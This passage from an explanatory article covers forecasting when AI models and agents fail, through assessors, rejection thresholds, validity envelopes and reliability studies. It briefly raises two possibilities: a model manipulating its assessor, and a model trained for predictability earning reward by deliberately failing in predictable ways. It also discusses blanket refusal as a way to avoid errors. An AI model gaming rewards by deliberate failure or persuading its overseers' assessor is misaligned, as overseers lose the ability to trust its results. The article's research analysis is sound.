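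The data may partly explain the assessor's weakness on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some benchmarks have demands that hardly overlap with the others', so holding one out of training leaves the assessor without comparable examples. They expect a collection that covers more combinations of demands to bring accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks up to the level for familiar tasks, but this is still a hypothesis. Calculating AUROC separately within each benchmark would be a more direct test, because the assessor could not raise its score just by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones.

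### Do the annotator's mistakes matter?

Five members of the team checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 cases, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated each case, and they discussed it if their ratings differed by two levels or more. The agreement index they used is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they differ as much as random ratings would. It averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o's ratings and the final human ratings. All five raters were co-authors of the paper, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would interpret the scales the same way.

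GPT-4o made some odd judgements. It rated a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters put it at 0, perhaps because they regarded it as natural science. But errors like this seem to have little effect on the assessor's accuracy. When the team repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, another large language model, the AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.835. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed less well with the human raters, it was 0.803. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.739 and 0.714 respectively.

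GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models under study. Its success was the easiest to predict, which may have been because it rated questions as harder when it couldn't answer them, so that the ratings contained information about its own results. However, GPT-4o was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama did the rating, so this can't be the main explanation.

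The ratings also can't reflect everything that affects an answer. Two wordings of the same question will usually get the same ratings even if a model answers only one of them correctly, and many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. No improvement in the annotator would remove these sources of error.

### Newer models and agents

The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025. The strongest, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models often succeeded even at level 5. A model that passes nearly everything leaves an assessor with few failures to learn from. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose adding harder questions and further scales, from 5 to 10+, for questions that currently get the top rating. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 improves on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives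 no separate figure for how well an assessor predicts GPT-5's success.

Current models are also more like the study's reasoning models than its other models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, and 0.68 to 0.73 for the other five reasoning models. The team attributes the gap largely to the shortage of very hard questions. If that is right, a harder collection should close it. Until someone builds one, the evidence for ADeLe is strongest for non-reasoning models, which developers have largely replaced.

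There is even less evidence about agents. The collection consists of text questions with answers that a program can check, and according to the preprint, few of them involve the interaction or adaptation that agents need. A rater can't judge how much logical reasoning the request "fix this bug" will take without seeing the code. The Animal-AI study suggests that assessors can work for agents when the features describe the surroundings as well as the goal, but its arena was small and its designers knew everything in it.

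METR's success curve is in effect an assessor for agents that uses only one feature, the time a task takes a human, which ADeLe's volume scale also measures. One could add ADeLe's other demand ratings and see how much of the variation in success between tasks of equal length they explain. The ADeLe team also invites others to write scales for propensities and values, which would extend the method from predicting mistakes to predicting unsafe behaviour.

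### Assessing a new model from a few questions

ADeLe's main assessors each need thousands of results from the model they assess. This is a problem when a new model arrives every few weeks, so several groups have tried to reuse what is known about older models.

The simplest way to cover many models is to train one assessor on all of them. The supplement describes a random forest trained on the results of all 15 models, with the model's name as an additional feature. It had 15 times as much data as each separate assessor but was no better, with an AUROC of 0.838 on familiar tasks. It also can't help with a sixteenth model, because its training data contains no results under that model's name.

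*100 instances is all you need* (2024) represents a new model by its results on a small set of reference questions instead of by its name. An assessor trained on earlier models combines these results with features of another question to predict how the new model will do on it. The exact choice of reference questions made little difference. In one set-up, the assessor sometimes did worse than simpler methods on new data, probably because it had fitted its training data too closely.

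Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, took this further with 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the same set of results. In its basic form, the chance that model $m$ answers question $x$ correctly is

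$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha_x(\theta_m-\delta_x)\big),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\delta_x$ is the question's difficulty, and $\alpha_x$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Krumdick and colleagues give each model one general ability and several more specific ones.

They estimated the properties of the questions from the results of 55 models and treated the other ten as new. After each answer from a new model, the method updates its estimate of the model's abilities. It then chooses the next question to reduce uncertainty about how the model will perform on the tasks of interest. In the basic version, other things being equal, the most informative questions are those the model has about an even chance of getting right, because a predictable result adds little information.

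After 16 questions, the predicted scores on 112 tasks that the new model hadn't attempted were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the error was still about 5 to 6 points, which suggests that a few questions are enough to get most of the accuracy this method can reach. Some questions also use far more resources than others, and one about faulty tables took about 60 times as many as one about world religions. By weighing the information each question provides against the resources it uses, Krumdick and colleagues reached the 7-point error with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

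These tasks were new to the model, but the method already had the other 55 models' answers to every question in them. On an unfamiliar task, by contrast, ADeLe has thousands of the model's results from other tasks but none from any model on that task. Item response theory can't forecast performance on a question that no model has answered, because it has no estimate of the question's difficulty, whereas ADeLe can rate the question from its text. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

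The 7-point error applies to average scores, so a company could use 16 questions to decide whether a new model is worth trying for legal work, but would need an assessor that works on single instances to decide which contracts to give it. ADeLe also has a reduced collection of 6,179 questions, which gives nearly the same ability profiles as the full one with less than half the questions.

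## How should one choose between a stronger system and a more predictable one?

A company with an assessor for each of two models still has to decide which model to use. Neither predictability nor accuracy is enough by itself, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable and average accuracy doesn't show where a model fails. Zhou and colleagues see a tension between predictability and accuracy. They also see a tension with effort, because a good predictor takes work to build.

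The choice depends largely on how bad a failure is. Suppose that, in the ideal case, car A completes 62.5% of journeys and its owner always knows in advance which ones, while car G completes 80% but fails without warning. Over 1,000 planned journeys, A's owner takes the train 375 times and never breaks down, while G's owner breaks down 200 times. A is therefore the better car if a breakdown is more than 375/200, or about 1.9, times as bad as taking the train. Compared with a car that fails at random once in 1,000 journeys, A is better only if a failure is more than 375 times as bad as taking the train, which is true of a fatal crash but not of a late parcel.

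### Comparing systems on both measures

One of the agenda's suggestions is to plot each system's accuracy against its predictability in a *Pareto* comparison. A buyer can rule out a system if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The remaining systems form the Pareto frontier, and the choice among them depends on what the buyer values.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this choice with two entrants in the Animal-AI competition. They write that Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, so a Pareto plot could make Juohmaru preferable. If Sparklemotion was more accurate, though, both agents are on the frontier, and the plot doesn't settle which one to choose.

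Sparklemotion doesn't seem to have been more accurate. Burnell and colleagues, from whom the example comes, reported "similar success rates" for the two agents on 99 simple tasks. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) analysed 69 simple tasks from the same competition in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, and reported success rates of 36% for Sparklemotion and 54% for Juohmaru. On those figures, Juohmaru was both more accurate and more predictable, so choosing it involved no trade-off between the two.

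A different pair of agents in the same data does require a choice between success and predictability. Burden and colleagues estimated a noise level for each agent, from 0, where the agent's abilities and the demands of the task determine its chance of success, to 1, where they make no difference. An agent called fep-bot succeeded slightly less often than Sparklemotion, on 32% of the tasks, but its noise level was only 0.08, compared with 0.31 for Sparklemotion. Few people would want either agent, since both failed on most of the tasks. The best agents don't require this choice, because those that succeeded on 99% of the tasks also had noise levels of about 0.02 or less.

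An agent's place on such a plot also depends on the information its assessor is given. Burnell and colleagues found Sparklemotion largely unpredictable from the size and distance of the reward. But it did much better when the reward was on one side than on the other (the left according to their main text, the right according to their appendix). They had classed the side as irrelevant because it shouldn't affect how hard a task is. Sparklemotion might have looked considerably more predictable if an assessor had been given the reward's side as well.

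### Refusing the doubtful cases

Under a rejection rule, the system handles a case only if the predicted chance of success, $\hat p$, is at least some threshold $\tau$. If the assessor is well calibrated, the success rate on the accepted cases is at least $\tau$, and usually well above it, because most accepted cases have forecasts higher than the threshold. In the data-wrangling study, a threshold of just 1% raised accuracy to 69%.

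The right threshold depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs $w$, a refusal costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing. Answering a question costs $(1-\hat p)\,w$ on average, so it is worth answering when

$$(1-\hat p)\,w\le c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \hat p\ge 1-\frac{c}{w}.$$

The threshold is 67% if an error is three times as bad as a refusal, and 95% if it is twenty times as bad. If a refusal is at least as bad as an error, the system should answer everything.

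People who compare systems for different users can't know all these costs, but they can draw an *accuracy-rejection curve*, which shows the result of every threshold. The horizontal axis is the share of cases rejected, and the vertical axis is the accuracy on the rest. The curve starts at the system's accuracy with no rejections and ends, by convention, at 100% when the system rejects everything.

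Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. System A gets 90 right, and its errors have no pattern. System B gets 70 right, but its assessor identifies all 70 in advance. Rejecting questions doesn't help A, because it still gets 90% of the remaining ones right on average, so its curve is flat. B's curve rises from 70% to 100% as the assessor rejects the 30 questions B would get wrong, then stays at 100%.

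Pacchiardi and colleagues take two measures from such a curve. The first, the *predictably valid region*, is the largest share of cases the system can accept while its errors stay within a set tolerance. The second is the area under the whole curve, for users who have no particular tolerance in mind.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Questions it can accept at 5% error tolerance | 0 | 70 to 73 |
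| Questions it can accept at 10% error tolerance | 100 | 70 to 77 |
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.95 |

B's higher figures come from using up the allowance for errors. With 70 right answers, B could also answer seven questions that its assessor expects it to get wrong and still be right at least 90% of the time. A sensible owner would stop at 70. The region is based on an average over the accepted cases, so it can include expected failures, while the cost-based threshold applies to each case separately and would exclude them.

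For B, the area under the curve is

$$\int_0^{0.3}\frac{0.7}{1-r}\,dr+0.7\times1=0.7\ln\frac{1}{0.7}+0.7\approx0.95,$$

where $r$ is the share rejected. This gives equal weight to every rejection rate, including 90%, which few users would tolerate. If we consider only rejection rates up to 50%, the two systems have the same average accuracy. B's whole lead comes from rates above that. A user who knows the costs can do without the area. A's ten errors cost $10w$ and B's thirty refusals cost $30c$, so B is better if an error is more than three times as bad as a refusal.

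The owner could also use both systems. B answers the 70 questions it is sure to get right and passes the other 30 to A. If A's errors are spread evenly, it gets 27 of those right. Together they answer 97 of the 100 questions correctly, more than either would alone, and refuse none. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest redirecting rejected inputs to a more reliable system or to a person. The owner must pay for two systems, though, and the arrangement works less well if the questions that are hard for B are also hard for A.

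An owner who relies on a predictably valid region also needs enough test cases to trust it. A system that gets 5% of accepted questions wrong still has about a one in twenty chance of answering 59 in a row correctly ($0.95^{59}\approx0.05$). Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% therefore takes at least 59 correct answers with no errors, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. B's 70 correct answers are enough for the 5% limit but not for the 1% limit.

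### The validity envelope

Zhou and colleagues give a more general definition in the appendix to their article. The *validity envelope* is the largest part of the ecosystem, $\mathcal E^{\omega,\sigma}$, that meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb V(\hat p,\mathcal E^{\omega,\sigma})\ge\omega\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E\big[S\big(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v\big)\big]\le\sigma .$$

Here $\omega$ is the lowest acceptable average validity and $\sigma$ is the highest acceptable penalty for the predictions, averaged over the cases inside the envelope. Validity can be any measurable outcome, so an engineer could also define an envelope for response time or energy use.

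The formula applies $\omega$ to the forecast validity, since an operator doesn't know the outcomes in advance. The limit on the penalty, $\sigma$, guards against an overconfident assessor that could meet that condition by forecasting success everywhere. If system A's assessor forecast a 100% chance of success on every question, A would seem to satisfy $\omega=0.95$. But the Brier penalty would be 0.10, so any $\sigma$ below 0.10 would exclude A.

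When the forecasts are calibrated and each outcome is either right or wrong, the limit $\sigma$ on the penalty often makes no difference. An assessor that always forecasts the success rate $q$ has a Brier penalty of $q(1-q)$, and no calibrated assessor has a higher one. If $q$ is at least the required success rate $\omega$, and $\omega$ is at least one half, the penalty can't exceed $\omega(1-\omega)$. For $\omega=0.95$ that is 0.0475, so a limit of $\sigma=0.05$ excludes no system that meets the required success rate.

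A stricter $\sigma$ can exclude useful systems. With $\omega=0.90$ and $\sigma=0.05$, A's envelope is empty because its penalty of 0.09 exceeds $\sigma$, while B's envelope contains 77 questions. A user who has accepted a 10% error rate has no obvious reason to give up A's 90 right answers just because nobody can say which ten are wrong. Someone who sets $\sigma$ this low needs a separate reason to care about surprise, such as staff being able to prepare for failures they expect.

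### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues applied these measures to real models in PredictaBoard, a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors. It includes results for 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

For each model, the researchers trained 12 assessors, one for each combination of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers and three standard classifiers. This made 492 pairs of a model and an assessor. They tested the assessors on held-back MMLU-Pro questions and, for 38 of the models, on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors hadn't trained on.

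Hiding the model's answer from the assessor also protects against manipulation, since a model that learns to persuade people might learn to persuade an assessor too.

Most assessors were only slightly better or worse than guessing, or than always forecasting the model's average. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler score near 0.15. An assessor would get that Winkler score if its forecasts correctly moved about two fifths of the way from the average towards certainty ($0.39^2\approx0.15$). None of the four text encodings was consistently best. XGBoost, the most flexible of the three classifiers, had the worst Winkler scores, which suggests poor calibration. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors weren't competitive either.

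At 20% error tolerance, the best pairs had large predictably valid regions. This 80% accuracy target was fairly easy, because the most accurate model already got 75% of the questions right. The regions shrank sharply when the required accuracy rose to 90%, and above 95% they were close to zero for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, as it does for systems A and B.

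On BIG-Bench Hard the regions were smaller, and different pairs of model and assessor performed best. A company that had chosen its pair using MMLU-Pro would therefore probably not have had the best one for these tasks. The choice of assessor mattered even for a fixed model. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, the accuracy-rejection curve varied substantially between assessors.

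### Why ADeLe's scores are higher

ADeLe's assessors had an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks, far above PredictaBoard's best. The demand ratings probably explain only a small part of the difference, because assessors using plain word embeddings, which are much like PredictaBoard's inputs, did almost as well on the same tasks.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the questions. ADeLe's assessors could raise their scores by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. MMLU-Pro's subjects also differ in difficulty, but much less than ADeLe's benchmarks do.

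Errors in the data may also contribute. ADeLe filtered out doubtful questions and marks, while PredictaBoard took most of its results from a public leaderboard. An assessor can't predict apparent failures caused by mistakes in the answer key, or the lucky guesses that are bound to occur in a multiple-choice test. The two projects also used different models and classifiers, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor matters.

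The demand ratings matter more on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word embeddings did no better than guessing. PredictaBoard's weak results on BIG-Bench Hard fit this pattern. Rating PredictaBoard's questions with ADeLe would show directly how much the ratings enlarge the predictably valid region.

### A better model or a better assessor?

A simple calculation shows why the regions shrink so fast, and whether accuracy or a good assessor does more to enlarge them. Suppose an assessor scores each question, and the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves determines the AUROC. The system accepts the highest-scoring questions until its errors reach the tolerance. The table gives the share of questions it can accept.

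| Error tolerance | Accuracy 75%, AUROC 0.70 | Accuracy 85%, AUROC 0.70 | Accuracy 75%, AUROC 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 24% | 71% | 65% |
| 5% | 3% | 20% | 39% |

The column for 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70 resembles PredictaBoard's best case, and its region shrinks sharply in much the same way. At 20% tolerance, ten more points of accuracy enlarge the region more than the better assessor does, and at 10% they enlarge it slightly more. At 5%, however, the better assessor gives a region about twice as large as the extra accuracy does. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so this reversal matters more than the exact figures.

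### Should predictability come before performance?

PredictaBoard's results don't fit well with the claim in the agenda's abstract that predictability should come before performance. At every tolerance the team tested, the best pairs of model and assessor all used models from the most accurate quarter. PredictaBoard's combined measures also reward accuracy directly, since a model that is always right gets the highest possible score with any assessor.

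This is only weak evidence against the claim, though. When assessors are barely better than guessing, the size of the region depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy, so the most accurate models are bound to have the largest regions. The results show that a buyer in early 2025 with these assessors would have done best to start from an accurate model, but not which models would have the largest regions with much better assessors, or at tolerances so strict that every region was almost empty.

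A buyer faces a trade-off only if the stronger system fails on some cases that the weaker one reliably gets right. Suppose system A were right on all 70 of the questions that B gets right, as well as 20 others. The buyer could then use B's assessor to select the same 70 questions and give them to A. This would be just as safe as using B, and the buyer could let A try the rest whenever the stakes were low. In the original example, A's errors are spread evenly, so there is a reason to keep B: A would get about seven of the 70 questions wrong.

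The trade-off also depends on nobody being able to find a pattern in the stronger system's failures. Because the assessor is a separate model, a company can often keep the stronger system and improve the assessor. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* describes the limit of this process, an ideal assessor whose only errors come from the base system's randomness. With such an assessor, a buyer would only need to consider how random each system is.

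The abstract's claim therefore makes more sense as advice about research than as a rule for buyers. Developers already compete on accuracy, and work on assessors may be the easier way to make a given model safe to use. A buyer should choose the more predictable system over the stronger one only when errors do much more harm than refusals and the stronger system's errors are hard to foresee.

### What refusals cost

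The calculations so far assume that all refusals are equally bad, which is rarely true. Refusing to write a wedding invitation is a nuisance, whereas refusing to answer an urgent medical question may do as much harm as a wrong answer. The threshold $1-c/w$ should therefore vary from case to case. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered measures that weight outcomes by how bad they are, but left them out of the benchmark because each application would need its own weights.

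Refusals also tend to fall on the hardest requests, since those have the lowest predicted chance of success. These may be the requests people most want help with. A lawyer who can draft a routine letter in five minutes gains little from a model that drafts only routine letters. The size of the predictably valid region doesn't reflect this, because it counts every accepted case equally.

A rejection rule can also make users careless about the cases it accepts. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that people may confuse increased safety with absolute safety and rely on the system too much. They judge that the benefits outweigh this danger but didn't test this. At 5% tolerance, one accepted answer in twenty may still be wrong, and a user who has stopped checking will miss it.

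### Simple systems can be hard to predict

Using a simpler system, such as a short list of rules in place of a large neural network, makes the system's behaviour easier to predict. Zhou and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily help predict whether its outputs will be valid. For example, a stopped clock always shows the same time, but one needs another clock to know when that time is right.

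The complaint router that always picks the fourth department has the same problem, because its assessor has to do part of the router's job. In general, the assessor has to learn whatever the base system hasn't learned about a task. A more complex router that sorts all clear complaints correctly could be easier to assess, because it would fail only on unclear ones. The assessor would then only have to judge whether a complaint is clear, not where it belongs.

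Simplicity makes a system more predictable when the system's limits coincide with something easy to observe. A delivery robot that can't climb stairs is predictable to anyone who knows whether the customer's building has a lift. Similarly, a rule-based chatbot is predictable if it answers only questions from a fixed list. These systems are predictable because the boundary between success and failure is visible, and a complex system can have such a boundary too.

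### Training systems to be predictable

The methods so far change only the assessor or the rejection rule. Zhou and colleagues also list ways to make the model itself more predictable. One is to change the *loss function*, the quantity that training minimises, so that errors on easy tasks count more than errors on hard ones. The model's failures should then shift towards hard tasks, where people expect them.

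Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 easy questions right and 30 of 50 hard ones, for an accuracy of 70%. After training with the new loss function, it gets 48 of the easy questions right but only 18 of the hard ones, and its accuracy falls to 66%. A user who gives it only easy questions now sees an error rate of 4% instead of 20%. If users tolerate at most 5% error and can judge only a question's difficulty, the model has gone from having no usable region to being usable for the easy half of the questions.

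A related proposal builds the rejection rule into the model by teaching it to decline tasks beyond its abilities, using people's expectations about difficulty as a guide. This makes wrong answers rarer, but a model that declines everything also never gives a wrong answer, so a provider would still have to count the refusals.

Other proposals change the model's internals. Researchers have found that neural networks become simpler and use their parameters more efficiently when they must also predict their own internal states. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may make them more predictable. But the reported gain is in simplicity, and as we saw with the stopped clock, a simpler system doesn't always have more predictable failures. Zhou and colleagues also propose using interpretability research, which tries to identify what a network's internal activity represents, to alter a model so that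 a particular assessor can predict it better. Better uncertainty estimates from the model could also help an external assessor.

Developers who train a model to be easier for its assessor to predict also need to reward success, without giving too much weight to the accuracy of the predictions. Otherwise the model can earn more reward by deliberately failing in predictable ways. The same problem can arise when a system forecasts its own success.

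There is little evidence yet on whether these methods work. Zhou and colleagues report no experiment in which one of them reduced $\mathbb Q$ or enlarged a predictably valid region. Pacchiardi and colleagues name three ways to do better on PredictaBoard: training more predictable models, building better assessors, and developing the two together. But their experiments used 41 existing models. A fair test would be to train two versions of a model with the same data and compute, one with the ordinary loss function and one with a modified one, then build the best available assessor for each and compare the accuracy-rejection curves. The curves would show how much accuracy the modified version had lost and at which tolerances that loss of accuracy was worth it.

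## Have more capable models become less predictable?

Developers have mostly trained their models to be more accurate, not more predictable. In September 2024, members of the Predictable AI group argued in *Nature* that this had made language models less reliable from a user's point of view. Their paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024), compared older and newer models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by an open scientific collaboration. The paper's conclusion is still the agenda's best-known empirical claim, although the models tested are now several generations old.

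The GPT models ranged from ada, a small version of GPT-3, to GPT-4. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, each model answered thousands of questions on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science, and rearranging information, such as putting a list in alphabetical order. The researchers ranked the questions by how difficult people think they are. They classified each reply as correct, incorrect or *avoidant*, meaning that the model said it couldn't answer or needed more information.

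The researchers found that newer models improved mainly on questions that people find hard, and much less on easy ones. This is the opposite of what Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022, which was that the mismatch between what people and models find difficult might shrink over time. All the models tended to make more errors on harder questions, so human difficulty helped predict errors, but no level of difficulty was free of them. Yael Moros Daval, one of the researchers, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that there is no "safe zone" where users can trust the models to work perfectly.

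The newer models also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that GPT-4 avoided answering far less often than GPT-3.5. People tend to decline more often as questions get harder, but the models did not.

The researchers also asked volunteers to judge the models' answers. The volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right, even though they could reply that they weren't sure.

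### When a refusal becomes a wrong answer

Suppose an older chatbot gets 40 out of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and declines 40. A newer one gets 65 right, 30 wrong and declines 5. The newer chatbot gives 25 more correct answers, but it also gives 10 more wrong answers and declines 35 fewer questions. It is therefore worse for any user who considers a wrong answer more than 3.5 times as bad as a refusal.

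This makes the newer chatbot less reliable for such users, but not necessarily less predictable in the agenda's sense. If the validity indicator is correctness, refusals and wrong answers both count as failures. An assessor given only the question would therefore predict a model's failures equally well if all its refusals became wrong answers. The change affects people who judge the reply itself, because a wrong answer is often harder to recognize than a refusal.

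### Better on every question, but harder to predict

The uneven improvement matters more for predictability. In this made-up example, half the questions are easy for people and half are hard, and a forecaster knows only which half a question is in.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy questions | 90% | 92% |
| Success on hard questions | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success | 55% | 81% |
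| AUROC of the best forecast | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Brier score of the best forecast (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.142 |
| Questions it can accept at 10% error tolerance | 50% | 55% |

The newer model does better on both kinds of question, but its failures are harder to predict because a question's difficulty separates them less well from its successes. Users are still better off with it, and can give it slightly more questions at the same error rate. The *Nature* result therefore makes it plausible that how hard a question is for people became a worse guide to errors, but not that the older models were better to use.

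### Criticisms and later models

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected outside experts' reactions to the paper. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, pointed out that the models tested were out of date, because *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. He tried the paper's example questions on OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, and it did much better on those that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, objected that anagrams, additions and geographical details are unusually hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. His colleague Josep Curto noted that the human participants were not experts.

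To address newer models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These examples show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were, because the researchers picked the examples. Any model that solves some hard questions and fails some easy ones will provide pairs like these anagrams.

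Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a similar pattern in current tools, which may make things up less than before but still state wrong answers confidently.

The *Nature* study also found that success depends on how the user words the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested this with paraphrased questions on six sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model. Larger models and models that reasoned at length changed their answers less often, but considerable instability remained.

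*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on all ten of a set of similar prompts. On instructions about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% and that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 83% to 40%. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently 4% of the time, it would have passed all ten only about 66% of the time ($0.96^{10}$). Its failures must therefore cluster on particular instructions, which an assessor could in principle learn to recognise.

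### Do agents know when they have failed?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models and a different kind of prediction. The researchers used two benchmarks to test agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because they contained errors, leaving 26.

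Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. These are reactive forecasts, since the agent has already seen its own work.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, which combines measures of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude. The AUROC of the agents' confidence ratings improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

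Part of the improvement in calibration may just reflect higher accuracy. The study's calibration score is one minus the expected calibration error, so an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate. On the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, the most accurate agent has a success rate of 80%, a calibration score of 0.80 and an AUROC of only 0.54. An agent that reported almost 100% confidence every time would probably get similar numbers. Another agent has a slightly lower success rate (74.6%) but a calibration score of 0.93 and an AUROC of 0.75, so its confidence is much more informative.

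The improvement in AUROC on τ-bench also started from a low level. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether an agent's accuracy rises when it skips the tasks it is least confident about. On τ-bench, most agents did no better than if they had skipped tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained a little. On GAIA, most agents gained something. The τ-bench results are also less certain because there are only 26 tasks. An agent with an 80% success rate fails the equivalent of about five, so a few unusual failures can change its AUROC considerably.

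### Why the answers differ

The *Nature* study tested whether people's sense of difficulty predicts a model's errors, and the agent study tested whether the agent's own confidence does. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested another kind of predictor, a trained assessor. On familiar tasks, the AUROC of ADeLe's assessors rose from 0.774 for OpenAI's old Davinci-002 to 0.882 for GPT-4o, then fell to 0.853 for o1.

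These results are compatible because unpredictability, $\mathbb Q$, depends on the family of predictors. Suppose a new model stops making arithmetic mistakes but still fails questions about obscure places. Its failures may look more random to someone who judges questions by how hard they are for humans, but may be easier to predict for an assessor that rates how much specialised knowledge each question requires. The model's own confidence may be the same for all its answers. The tasks also differ. An agent that has to search the web can fail in many ways that a model solving an anagram can't.

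The evidence therefore doesn't show that more capable models have become less predictable in general. The evidence of a decline is strongest for people who predict success from a task's difficulty, and it comes mostly from models released before 2024. For predictions based on agents' own confidence, the evidence better supports the conclusion that predictability has improved more slowly than accuracy, and on some tasks hardly at all.

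### Failures that no assessor can foresee

An agent may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on another with the same instructions. Rabanser and colleagues measured this with *outcome consistency*, the average of an agent's scores over all tasks. If the agent succeeds on a fraction $\hat p$ of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. The task score is 1 if all attempts have the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

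With the corrected formula, the leaderboard's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, and the most accurate agent scores 0.85. With five attempts, a task with mixed results scores either 0.36 (one or four successes) or 0.04 (two or three). A score of 0.85 therefore means between 16% and 23% of the tasks had mixed results. For the agent that scored 0.55, the share was between 47% and 70%.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. But the four most accurate agents on the leaderboard also have the four highest consistency scores. Both high and very low accuracy make consistency easier to achieve. One agent that succeeds on only 17% of tasks scores 0.80 for consistency, mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

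Language models normally choose each token partly at random. The researchers turned this off where possible, but results still varied because small rounding differences in the computation can lead to a different token and then a different course of action. These differences can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. The researchers warn that agents may be less consistent at the settings that give the best accuracy.

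This variation limits how well any assessor can do before the run starts. If an agent's chance of success on a task is $p$, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which follows directly from the consistency formula:

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1-(2p-1)^2}{4}$$

For the most accurate agent, this gives a limit of $(1-0.85)/4\approx0.04$. An estimate from five attempts understates the true variation by a fifth on average, so the corrected limit is about 0.05. Forecasting 80% for every task would score 0.16, so at most about 70% of that uncertainty could be predicted, and the rest is chance. For the agent with a consistency of 0.55, which succeeds on about half its tasks, the corrected limit is about 0.14. Always forecasting its average would score 0.25, so more than half of its uncertainty is chance.

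The most accurate agent's confidence ratings fall far short of this limit. Their Brier score is 0.19, so always forecasting the agent's average success rate would have been more accurate, even though the agent gave each rating after finishing the task. A predictor could do much better, but it couldn't be perfect. The limit doesn't apply to a reactive assessor, because it can check what happened in a particular run.

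### Does longer reasoning make results more consistent?

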